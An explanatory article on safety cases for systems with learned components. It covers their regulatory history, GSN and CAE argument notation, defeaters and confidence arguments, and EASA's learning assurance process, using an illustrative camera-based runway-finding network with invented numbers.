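# Safety cases for learned systems: how argument and evidence justify confidence in AI behaviour

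## What is a safety case, and why does a learned system need one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case. In most industries that use the method, an independent regulator challenges the case and can stop the activity if it falls short. British nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and military equipment operate under safety cases. Engineers are now trying to write them for systems with a learned part, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. This is harder because a learned part lacks much of what engineers normally use to argue that software is safe.

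### The definition, piece by piece

The most widely borrowed definition of a safety case comes from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, Def Stan 00-056. The ministry's guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats it. The definition requires a "structured argument", supported by a "body of evidence", that makes a convincing, understandable and sound case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

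An argument has structure when a reader can follow it from the main claim, through smaller claims, to the evidence for each one. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram so that readers can do this. A folder of test reports is not a safety case if nobody has written down why those reports are enough. ASEMS lists factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information as evidence, so an expert's opinion counts, though a reviewer will probably want to know what it is based on.

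The phrases "given application" and "given environment" limit the claim. A camera system may be safe for advising a pilot in daylight but unsafe for steering the aircraft at night, even with the same software. Anyone who changes the use or the conditions has to argue the case again.

A safe system still carries some risk. British law mostly uses the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator has to keep reducing a risk until further protection would cost far more than it is worth. The argument that a system is safe is not a proof either. ONR's *Safety cases*, the 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that whoever writes a case should point out its weak spots, including places where they have been optimistic.

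A safety case is one type of assurance case, which is the same kind of argument made for any property, such as security or reliability. Safety and security cases often overlap. If tampering with a camera could bring down an aircraft, the safety case has to draw on the security case.

### From reactor licences to oil platforms

In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal start of the safety case to 1965, the year of a later Nuclear Installations Act. That Act requires a licence to run a nuclear installation, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case.

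The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after a disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. According to the government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990), inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had been convicted over some of them. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that compliance with detailed prescriptive regulations "was not sufficient to ensure safety" (quoted in Zotov, 2021, *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*). He made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that the first was for regulations to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations requiring this came into force on 31 May 1993.

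Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, uses two British factory laws to show the difference between prescribing a solution and setting a goal. Under the power press regulations of 1965, once someone had set a press's tools, nobody could use the press until an appointed person had inspected and tested all its safety devices. The Factories Act of 1961 required secure fencing around every dangerous part of machinery, but left the factory to decide which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A safety case regime goes further than the second law by requiring the operator to find the hazards, choose the protections and argue that they are enough. Once the regulator accepts the case, running the plant in any other way is an offence, so the regime is not self-regulation.

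Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case rather than from the finished document. While preparing theirs, the operators of one 1970s platform realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications.

Prescriptive rules deserve more credit than they usually get, because they work well when the machine is familiar and people already know how it hurts them. The power press rules, enforced by inspectors, had a wide reputation for cutting accidents dramatically. Safety cases can go wrong in a different way, when the argument turns into paperwork. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six industries and found both this complaint and a shortage of evidence that safety cases work. Reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by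 more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases, but a before-and-after figure cannot show how much of the fall they caused. The complaint about paperwork persists. In June 2026 Britain's nuclear regulator replaced two of its guides with a single simpler one, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as a return to practical documents that operators use to run their sites safely.

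### A camera that finds the runway

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works through an example of a learned system in its concept paper on machine learning, which gives companies an early view of what the agency will probably expect of them. Daedalean's system guides small aircraft to hard-surface runways by day in clear weather. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. Conventional software prepares each image, a neural network locates the runway in it, and more conventional software works out the aircraft's position from the network's output and smooths the result over time. The pilot still flies the aircraft and sees how far it is to the side of, above or below the proper approach path, much as with a radio-based instrument landing system.

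A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. To train this one, people mark the four corners of the runway in many images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the marks. Engineers then freeze the weights, so the network does not keep learning in flight.

The team divides its images into three sets. The algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set. Engineers use the validation set during development to compare versions of the network and choose settings. They hold back the test set until the end to check how the finished network performs on images that were not used to build it. The team has to divide the images carefully because two frames from the same approach look so alike that training on one is almost the same as training on the other. In EASA's example, the developers divide the images by runway and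 by landing, so that the test set includes some runways that are not in the training set. A separate group assembles the test set, and the developers have no access to it.

The goal is generalisation, which means good performance on new images from the conditions the system is meant for. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write *r* for the network's error over all possible data and *r̂* for its error on the data engineers have. Engineers can't compute *r* because they can't collect all possible images. A network generalises well when *r* is low and close to *r̂*.

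The conditions the system is meant for, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), must also be defined. For the landing system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope (the angle of descent), sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, as well as brightness and contrast, which depend on the camera. Strictly, EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions around the whole system and "ODD" for those that apply to the learned component, with a trace linking the two.

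The word "validation" causes trouble because machine-learning engineers and safety engineers use it differently. In machine learning, it means trying out versions of a model on the validation set. In safety engineering, it means checking that the requirements are right for the real use, while verification means checking that the system meets them. Suppose a requirement allows the network to misplace a runway corner by four pixels. A machine-learning engineer validates the network by choosing the version with the smallest corner error. A safety engineer validates the requirement by asking whether a four-pixel error is tolerable in a landing, which comparing versions of the network cannot determine.

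In an illustrative version of the system, with invented numbers, the ODD covers paved runways, daylight, visibility of at least 5 km and a glide slope of 3 degrees. The test set has 20,000 images, 50 from each of 400 approaches. The network places all four corners within four pixels in 99.5% of the images.

### Severity, failure rates and assurance levels

Aviation safety engineers list the ways a function can fail, called failure conditions, and grade each by the worst harm it could do to the aircraft and the people in it. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the equipment involved.

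| Severity | Typical effect | Target rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Clearly smaller safety margins, a harder job for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
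| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

These are the targets for large aeroplanes, and regulators accept higher failure rates on small ones. EASA classifies the landing system's possible failures as Hazardous at worst if the system only displays guidance, and expects to consider more severe failures if it is connected to an autopilot. The illustrative system uses the large-aeroplane figures, so its target for a Hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and its assurance level is B.

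Failure rates suit parts such as pumps, because engineers can estimate how often they wear out. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and there is no good way to count undiscovered mistakes per flight hour. Aviation therefore uses levels to grade the care that goes into development, an approach called development assurance. DO-178B, the 1993 edition of the standard for airborne software, had 66 objectives for level A and 28 for level D. EASA merges the aircraft levels with those for air traffic systems into one scale from 1 to 5, on which aircraft levels A, B, C and D become 1, 2, 3 and 5.

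Like a safety case, a list of objectives rests on an argument, even if the committee never wrote that argument down. For ordinary software, the argument is roughly that the requirements are right, every line of code traces back to a requirement, and tests cover the requirements, so the software does what it should and nothing else. Vidot and colleagues, of Airbus and the University of Toulouse, show where this argument fails for a learned component. Nobody can describe in text every way a runway might look in all light and weather, so millions of images have to stand in for part of the requirement. No single weight in the trained network traces back to a requirement. Training can also introduce behaviour that nobody intended and that the usual checks cannot rule out.

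One response, which seems sensible, is to write new objectives that suit learning, as EASA is doing under the name learning assurance. People trust the old objectives because of decades of safe flying under them, and the new ones have no such record yet. Until they do, somebody has to explain why this evidence is enough for this system, and that explanation is a safety case, even if it is called something else. The drawback is that an argument written for one product gets far fewer critical readers than a standard that a whole industry has examined.

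### Why a good test score is not enough

The illustrative network is right on 99.5% of images it has never seen, but that score alone doesn't show that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general by comparing it to aerospace. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and the fact that they don't crash in tests is one step in the argument for their safety.

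The score counts every wrong image equally, whatever hazard it creates. If the network misses the runway altogether, the display goes blank and the pilot lands by eye, which is a nuisance. Mistaking a taxiway for the runway is more dangerous, because the display then shows guidance towards the taxiway without indicating any uncertainty.

The score also depends on the conditions in which the team collected its images. If most of the 400 approaches took place in summer, a score of 99.5% is weak evidence that the system works in low winter sun on a wet runway, even though the stated ODD includes those conditions.

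The risk of an accident also depends on how the wrong images are distributed. An error rate of 0.5% on 20,000 images is 100 wrong images. If they were scattered singly over 100 approaches, they might do no harm, because the software that smooths the position over time can absorb one bad frame among 50. But the same 100 images could make up two complete approaches, which would be one landing in 200. At one landing per flight hour, that is 5 × 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 50,000 times the target for a Hazardous failure.

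Other protections might make up the difference. The system in EASA's example switches off its guidance when an image looks unfamiliar or its uncertainty is high, and the pilot can look out of the window. In the bad version of the illustrative case, these protections together would have to catch all but one in 50,000 of the wrong approaches. Whether they could depends on the uncertainty estimate, the display and the pilot's attention, and the network's test score measures none of these.

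## How is the argument in a safety case built?

A safety case for the illustrative landing system (the "runway finder") has to cover the neural network, the software that smooths the position, the monitor that switches off doubtful guidance, and the pilot. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, is one of the two main notations for drawing such an argument.

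### The parts of a GSN diagram

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six elements and two kinds of arrow.

A goal is a claim, written in a rectangle as one statement that is either true or false, such as "The runway finder is acceptably safe in its stated conditions." A solution is a circle that points to an item of evidence, such as a test report. Its label is a noun phrase because a solution is not a claim.

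A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it, for example "argue over each hazard". Authors often make the mistake of hiding a claim in a strategy. If someone writes "argue over each hazard, all of which the team has found", nothing lower in the diagram supports the claim that the team has found every hazard.

The other three elements give background. Context is information a reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy, such as a list of hazards or a definition of "acceptably safe". An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A justification explains why the author chose a particular goal or strategy. Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches them, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

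An arrow with a solid head, called SupportedBy, runs from a goal down to whatever supports it. An arrow with a hollow head, called InContextOf, runs sideways to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks an argument that the author has not developed.

When two goals support a third, the author is asserting that the third is true if the first two are, but drawing the arrows doesn't make that assertion true. In the working group's example, the goal "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met" rests directly on a solution labelled "Plant design". The notation allows this, but a reader can't tell how the design meets the requirement.

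### Warrants, and a second notation

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 book *The Uses of Argument* influenced the early development of GSN, called the missing piece in that example a warrant. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through Toulmin's best-known example, in which the claim is that a man called Harry is a British subject. The datum, or supporting fact, is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that people born in Bermuda will usually be British subjects, and its backing is the law on nationality. Because the rule has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier ("presumably") and a rebuttal, which states the circumstances that would defeat the claim, such as Harry having become an American.

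For the runway finder, the datum might be that the network did well on the test images, and the claim might be that it will do well in service. The warrant is then something like "a network that does well on held-back images from its stated conditions will usually do well on new images from those conditions". Writing the warrant down lets a reader ask what backs it and whether the test images came from those conditions.

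The second main notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), makes the warrant more prominent. The safety consultancy Adelard developed it, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim much as GSN defines a goal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim. Some authors add side claims, which state what else has to be true for the rule to apply. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists side claims among the standard building blocks of a recent version of CAE.

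| Role | GSN | CAE | Toulmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author asserts | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| The facts it rests on | Solution | Evidence | Datum |
| Why the facts support it | Strategy, justification | Argument, side claim | Warrant, backing |
| What would defeat it | Challenge | Defeater | Rebuttal |

A GSN strategy corresponds only roughly to a CAE argument. The strategy describes a step in the reasoning and is optional, whereas the argument is supposed to be the rule that permits the step, but people leave it out too. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE case for an AI system in which the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between.

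### The runway finder, from claim to evidence

Here is part of a safety case for the runway finder, written as an indented list instead of a diagram. As before, the numbers are invented. A "misleading approach" is one on which the network misplaces the runway for so long that the smoothing software can't compensate for the error.

- Goal: The runway finder is acceptably safe in its stated conditions.
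  - Context: The conditions are paved runways, daylight, visibility of at least 5 km and a glide slope of 3 degrees.
  - Context: "Acceptably safe" means that each hazard meets the target rate for its severity.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard.
    - Assumption: The list of hazards is complete.
    - Goal: The risk from losing guidance is acceptable. (Undeveloped.)
    - Goal: The pilot follows misleading guidance at most once in 10 million flight hours.
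      - Strategy: Multiply the failure rates of the network, the monitor and the pilot.
        - Assumption: There is one landing per flight hour.
        - Assumption: An approach that gets past one protection is no harder than average for the next.
        - Justification: The pilot is flying the aircraft and can see the runway, so it is fair to count the pilot as a protection.
        - Goal: At most 1 approach in 100 is misleading.
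          - Solution: Network test report.
        - Goal: The monitor misses at most 1 misleading approach in 1,000.
          - Solution: Monitor test report.
        - Goal: Across the stated conditions, pilots follow misleading guidance at most 1 time in 100.
          - Solution: Simulator trial report.

The argument moves from the two hazards to the top goal by enumeration. If the list of hazards is complete and every hazard meets its target, the system is acceptably safe, because the context defines "acceptably safe" that way.

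Multiplying the probabilities in the three requirements (one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 100) gives the figure for the misleading-guidance goal, one in 10 million approaches. At one landing per flight hour, this exactly meets the 10⁻⁷ target for a Hazardous failure and leaves no margin.

At the lowest level of the argument, each step generalises from a sample. Suppose the 100 wrong images in the network test were scattered singly, so that none of the 400 approaches was misleading. If the true rate of misleading approaches were 1 in 100, this result would occur less than 2% of the time. The monitor caught all of 5,000 simulated misleading approaches. With the monitor turned off in the simulator, pilots followed misleading guidance on none of 500 approaches. In each case the warrant is that the sample resembles what the system will encounter in service.

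### Taking an assumption away

Suppose the assumption that one protection's hard cases are no harder than average for the next is false. Glare from a low sun confuses the camera and also dazzles the pilot. In the worst case, glare causes all of the misleading approaches, and a dazzled pilot follows the display half the time. The rate is then 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, or 50 times the target.

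The misleading-guidance goal fails, and so does the top goal. But all three goals at the bottom can still be true. The pilots' figure is an average across the stated conditions, so if glare is rare, a poor record in glare barely changes it. All three reports may also be accurate. A reviewer who checked only the evidence would miss the fault, which is in the step that combines the evidence.

The top goal depends on the assumption that the hazard list is complete. If someone realises that the display can freeze on an old position, that assumption fails and the top goal loses its support, but the claims about the two known hazards are as well supported as before.

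How far the damage spreads also depends on how the supporting claims combine. The runway finder's argument multiplies its protections together, so a large enough failure in any one of them breaks the claim above. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes a claim with separate support from the product, the development process and experience in the field. Losing one of these would weaken the claim but might not defeat it. Both arguments use the same SupportedBy arrows, so a reader can't tell from the diagram alone which kind of argument it is. The working group leaves the decision to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text.

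### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if the supporting claims, when true, guarantee the conclusion, and inductive if they only make it probable. The multiplication in the runway finder's case is deductive once a reader grants its assumptions. The steps from the test reports are inductive, since 400 good approaches can't guarantee that the next one will be good.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues say in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that safety cases can mix deductive and inductive steps, but that inductive steps typically dominate. Toulmin had a more general reason to expect this. If somebody has checked that all of Jack's sisters have red hair, they may conclude that Anne, one of the sisters, has red hair. Although this looks like pure deduction, Anne may have dyed her hair since the check, unless the sisters are all in sight now. Test evidence has the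 same weakness, because engineers collect it before the flights they want to make claims about.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, describe traditional engineering safety cases as typically deductive, and say that AI pushes the reasoning towards induction and statistics. This seems to overstate how deductive the traditional cases are. Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which tests of ordinary software can mislead. For example, the test cases may not capture the safety requirements, or the testers may have run a different version of the program. Lee and colleagues' claim about AI is more convincing, because the runway finder has no complete written specification to test against.

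An author can often turn an inductive step into a deductive one by adding an assumption. For example, multiplying the three rates gives only a plausible estimate unless the author adds the assumption about hard cases. The answer then follows with certainty, but the doubt has moved to whether the assumption is true. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, favours steps that are as close to deductive as possible. This is useful because it makes the doubt easier to find, though it doesn't reduce it.

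### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why some part of the argument might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust an item of evidence. An undercutting defeater attacks an inference, by showing how the premises could be true and the conclusion false. For instance, if a car is doing 80 mph, it seems to follow that the driver is breaking the speed limit, until someone points out that the car is on a private road. (Usage varies, and the GSN standard itself defines "rebuttal" and "undercutting" in two different ways, which its authors acknowledge and plan to fix.)

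In GSN, a defeater is an extra goal or solution with a dashed arrow, called Challenges, pointing to the element it disputes. A cross over an element marks it as defeated. Authors can also challenge a defeater, and if that challenge succeeds, the original element stands again.

Suppose reviewers raise three defeaters against the runway finder's case.

The first is undermining because the network had already seen images from 20 of the 400 test landings during training. The team can answer it by dropping those landings and scoring the network on the other 380. If none of those 380 is misleading, the evidence is still sound, though it rests on slightly fewer landings.

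The low sun is an undercutting defeater because it undermines the multiplication. The team could narrow the stated conditions to exclude flights with the sun near the horizon. Glare from wet runways would remain, but the team might judge it rare enough to record in the case as residual doubt, meaning a doubt they know about and accept. A claim with too many exclusions is easy to support but not much use, as in the working group's example, "The system is safe on Tuesdays".

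The third is a rebutting defeater. In flight trials, 5 approaches out of 100 were misleading, but the claim allows only 1. The team suspects a badly mounted camera but hasn't confirmed it. Until it does, this defeater is open, and the claim about the network and every claim above it are in doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. Accepting this one would be hard to defend, since the case depends on the network's figure being right.

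The search for defeaters has no natural end, because someone can always think of another way for an inductive step to fail. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises reviewers to use judgement rather than pursue unattainable deductive certainty. Authors can also game the process by listing many weak objections and refuting them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about defeaters that inflate confidence, and proposes that authors record why they raised each defeater, what they assumed in judging it and how badly it could damage the argument. Authors should also give their reasons for dismissing a defeater, so that a reviewer can check them. Counting resolved defeaters is a poor substitute for this check because, as *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out, the count doesn't define how much confidence should rise with each one.

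### Separating safety from confidence

Many of a reviewer's questions about the runway finder are about how it was tested, such as whether the test team kept its images away from the developers and whether it tested the version that will fly. If the answers go into the main argument, the argument soon becomes so long that nobody can follow how the system controls its hazards.

Hawkins and colleagues propose splitting the case into a safety argument, which contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. In GSN, a small black square on an arrow, called an assurance claim point, marks where part of the confidence argument attaches to an inference, an item of evidence or a piece of context.

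In the runway finder's case, the goal "at most 1 approach in 100 is misleading" belongs in the safety argument, while "the developers had no access to the test images" goes in the confidence argument, attached to the arrow between that goal and its test report. The assumption that the hazard list is complete stays in the safety argument as a bare statement. The confidence argument gives it some support by explaining how the team looked for hazards and why it thinks it found them all.

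At each point, the confidence argument has to show good grounds for the assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and show that those gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. Unlike a defeater, an assurance deficit is not a specific reason to think anything is wrong, but it is a sensible place to look for defeaters.

Their example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. They argue that this is tolerable because no such faults have been reported in the software and tests of the finished pump would probably expose an error in the document. When a deficit isn't tolerable, the team can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add independent evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument, for example by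 running more tests. The team normally can't eliminate every deficit, so the effort it spends on each one should match the risk that deficit creates.

The split has limits, some of which Hawkins and colleagues point out. A large case has too many assertions for each to get its own confidence argument, so authors have to choose the ones that matter most for reducing risk. Checking the assertions one at a time can also miss a weakness that several of them share. For example, the network test and the simulator trial might each look acceptable separately even if both left out low sun.

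A learned component also makes it harder to separate the safety argument from the confidence argument. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues attach confidence arguments to the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the test results, which leaves the safety argument very short. For ordinary software, facts about how engineers built the product are mostly reasons for confidence. But the runway finder's training images also determine what it treats as a runway. If they include no wet runways, the omission leaves a gap in the evidence and may also cause the system to fail on a wet runway.

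## How does EASA's learning assurance work?

Engineers who write ordinary aviation software trace every line of code to a requirement, and justify or delete any line that has none. When they test the code against those requirements, they also measure how much of it the tests ran, which exposes any untested parts.

The runway finder's network passes these checks too easily. Its code multiplies numbers, adds them up and passes on the results, and a single test image runs nearly all of it. With different weights, the same code could find cats instead of runways. The network's ability to find runways comes from its weights, which came from the training images. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, write that in machine learning "data and code drive the function instead of code only".

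EASA keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole, because engineers can still split "guide the pilot to the runway" into requirements for the camera, the network and the display. Learning assurance applies below that level, where the data determine the network's behaviour.

### What the definition covers

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, defines learning assurance as all the planned and systematic actions that a company uses to show, "at an adequate level of confidence", that it has found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. As a result, the learned component should meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and should generalise sufficiently and be sufficiently robust.

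The errors in question are mistakes in the process, such as marking a runway corner in the wrong place or putting the same landing in both the training set and the test set. A wrong answer from the finished network isn't necessarily an error of this kind, because a team can do everything properly and still end up with a network that misplaces the runway in 0.5% of images. The team can't fix such an answer by editing one weight, so it has to change the data or the settings and train again, which may produce wrong answers elsewhere.

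The definition mentions a specified level of performance because a learned component will sometimes be wrong. Ordinary software either meets a requirement or has a bug, but the requirements for a learned component have to specify how often it may be wrong, and the safety assessment has to account for those errors.

EASA uses "generalisation" in the same sense as above. It distinguishes stability from robustness. A model is stable if small fluctuations in its input, such as camera noise, barely change its output. It is robust if it copes with adverse conditions, which include rare cases inside the ODD, images from outside the ODD, and images constructed to fool it.

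EASA sets no numerical thresholds for "adequate" or "sufficient". The company proposes and documents the acceptable levels, which EASA expects to vary with the use. Someone still has to explain why a given level, such as 99.5% for a landing, is enough.

EASA calls the component in the definition an AI/ML constituent. It is a level between the whole system and a single item of software or hardware, and EASA needs this level because a network can do little without the software around it. A constituent has a fixed boundary and supports one function. It contains at least one item with a learned model, along with the conventional items that prepare the model's input and process its output. For the runway finder, the constituent would probably include the image preparation, the network and the position software, but not the camera or the display.

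### Two projects with Daedalean

EASA developed the method with Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the landing system. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and produced the W-shaped process, EASA's development cycle for learned components. EASA called the project's report a first major step in defining learning assurance.

The first project concentrated on generalisation and mostly set aside the computers on which a network trains and runs, according to Cima and colleagues' report on the second project. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and covered those computers, explainability and some open questions about safety assessment. Its example was a network that spots other aircraft.

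The second report also corrected the first on how the test set may be used. Some wording from 2020 suggested that engineers could go back and forth between training a model and trying it on the test set. Cima and colleagues call this somewhat misleading, and place the whole cycle of training and comparison in the training step, which does not involve the test set. Engineers may evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because otherwise they lose the guarantee about new data that the test set was supposed to give.

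Daedalean helped to shape the process and had a stake in the outcome, because it hoped to sell systems that would need EASA's approval. Its involvement also provided a real product to try ideas on. EASA opened its first draft guidance to public comment in April 2021.

### Requirements and data

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V that goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. The W joins two Vs. The first ends with a trained and tested model, and the second ends with that model working on the aircraft's own computer. The conventional parts of the system go through an ordinary V in parallel. EASA expects teams to loop back often, especially between data and training.

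EASA sets about fifty objectives for learning assurance, each with a code, such as DM for data management or LM for the management of learning. Many objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's current idea of how a company might meet them. None of this is binding yet. The company starts with a plan that covers every step and explains how it will meet the objectives (DA-01).

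The requirements step produces a reviewed description of what the constituent must do and in what conditions. Under DA-03, the team defines the parameters of the ODD and traces them to the whole system's operating conditions. Under DA-04, it writes requirements for the data, including how accurate the labels must be, how the team will know where each image came from, and how independent the three data sets must be.

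The ODD doesn't have to match the system's conditions exactly. A team can make it narrower if the network performs badly in part of the range. In exceptional cases, the team can make it wider for a few parameters, because training beyond the system's limits may improve the network within them. For example, the runway finder is used on a 3-degree glide slope, but its training images might cover slopes from 2 to 4 degrees.

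Later steps often create requirements that don't trace back to a higher-level requirement. For example, if the team shrinks every image to save computing time, the network can no longer make out a distant runway, so it needs a new limit on distance. EASA calls this a derived requirement, and under DA-08 the team has to show that it passed every derived requirement to the people doing the safety assessment. Otherwise, they might not know about the limit.

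EASA's draft of the next issue, Proposed Issue 3, apparently gives the ODD an even bigger role. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA treats the operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers who can't say which rule produced an answer can still say that the network was operating within the declared conditions when it produced it. This is a much weaker claim, because it means only that the team should have tested the network on similar images, and the answer could still be wrong.

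Companies also have to work out for themselves how to write a good ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for writing one and applies it to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same use. The added detail gives the team more to check its data against, but even a detailed ODD can omit the condition that causes an accident.

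Data management turns these requirements into the training, validation and test sets. In supervised learning (the "SL" in DM-02-SL), people label each training example with the right answer. The team has to check that these labels meet the data requirements, because the network is trained to reproduce them. Under DM-06, the team divides the data into the three sets and keeps them independent. It also checks throughout that the data are accurate, complete and representative of the ODD (DM-07), which is probably the hardest part of this step.

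### Training and testing the model

Before training, the team decides how it will train the model, a step EASA calls learning process management. Under LM-02, the team records the type of model, the learning algorithm, the error measure that training will minimise, the training computers, and the performance it expects on each data set. Recording the expected performance before training makes it harder for the team to settle for whatever score the network reaches. The team also confirms that the finished system can't go on learning in service, since EASA doesn't yet accept systems that do.

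LM-04 belongs to the same step and is the most demanding objective in the process. It requires the team to quantify how far the model's error in service could exceed its error in development, by showing that the gap is smaller than ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. This bound holds only if the data come from the same conditions as the flights. EASA accepts that, for large neural networks, theoretical bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests deriving bounds from a large test set.

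The training step produces a single trained model and a record of the training process. Under LM-05, the record includes curves showing how the error fell during training and the results on the validation set. LM-07-SL covers the choice between simple and complex models. A model that is too simple misses real patterns (bias), while one that is too complex fits chance features of the particular training images, so a different batch of images would have produced a noticeably different network (variance). The team has to show that it took both into account and that it can reproduce the training.

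The team then uses the test set for the first time, in the step EASA calls learning process verification. Under LM-09, the team measures the trained model's performance on the test set and passes the result to the safety assessment. Under LM-13, it checks robustness, including with images from outside the ODD.

If the result is bad, the team goes back to the data or the training settings, which can be expensive. Suppose the runway finder's network fails on wet runways in the test set. The developers look at the failures, add similar images to the training set and retrain the network. The test set has now influenced the network, so a better score on it is no longer reliable evidence of how the network will perform on new landings. EASA warns that the team may need a new, independent test set, which for the runway finder would mean images from another 400 approaches.

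When the model passes, the team writes a final description of it (LM-15). This gives the second half of the W a complete specification, which the first half lacked. The engineers who put the network on the aircraft's computer can compare their version with the trained model image by image.

### Moving the model onto the aircraft

The model that runs on the aircraft, called the inference model, is different from the trained model. Engineers freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training, convert the file to another format, and often change the arithmetic so that the model runs faster on a small computer. Under IMP-04, they identify each change and check its effect on behaviour and performance. They then implement the model in software or hardware using the usual aviation standards (IMP-05).

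EASA distinguishes changes that affect the model's behaviour from changes that don't. Anything that affects behaviour belongs in the training step, so that the team tests its consequences along with the rest of the model (LM-06). The distinction isn't always clear. EASA lists quantisation (storing numbers less precisely) among the changes that may affect behaviour, but it lets engineers choose a "fixed point format" during implementation, which can amount to nearly the same thing.

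The line depends on how much difference the team tolerates. Suppose the converted network's estimate of a runway corner may differ from the trained network's by up to 0.2 pixels. An estimate that was 3.9 pixels off could then be 4.1 pixels off, and an image that passed the four-pixel limit would fail. One such image hardly matters, but the team should count how many there are.

Neural networks often run on graphics processors (GPUs), and existing aviation guidance doesn't cover some of their features, such as the complicated ways parallel tasks can interfere with each other. EASA says these chips will need specific guidance. In January 2024, Cima and colleagues' report gained an appendix on the use of GPUs.

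The team next verifies the inference model. Under IMP-06, it shows that the conversion preserved every property it was meant to preserve. Under IMP-08, it runs the test set again on the inference model and explains any difference from the earlier score. Reusing the test set is reasonable because nobody has trained on it in between. The team then puts the model into the constituent and tests the constituent against the requirements (IMP-11), first on the actual flight computer and then with realistic connections to the rest of the subsystem, including the camera.

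### Checking the checks

EASA also asks the team to review its own verification. Under DM-08, the team confirms that the ODD and the data sets were suitable, which it can do only after the inference model has passed its tests. Under LM-16 and IMP-12, it confirms that the tests of the trained model and of the constituent are complete.

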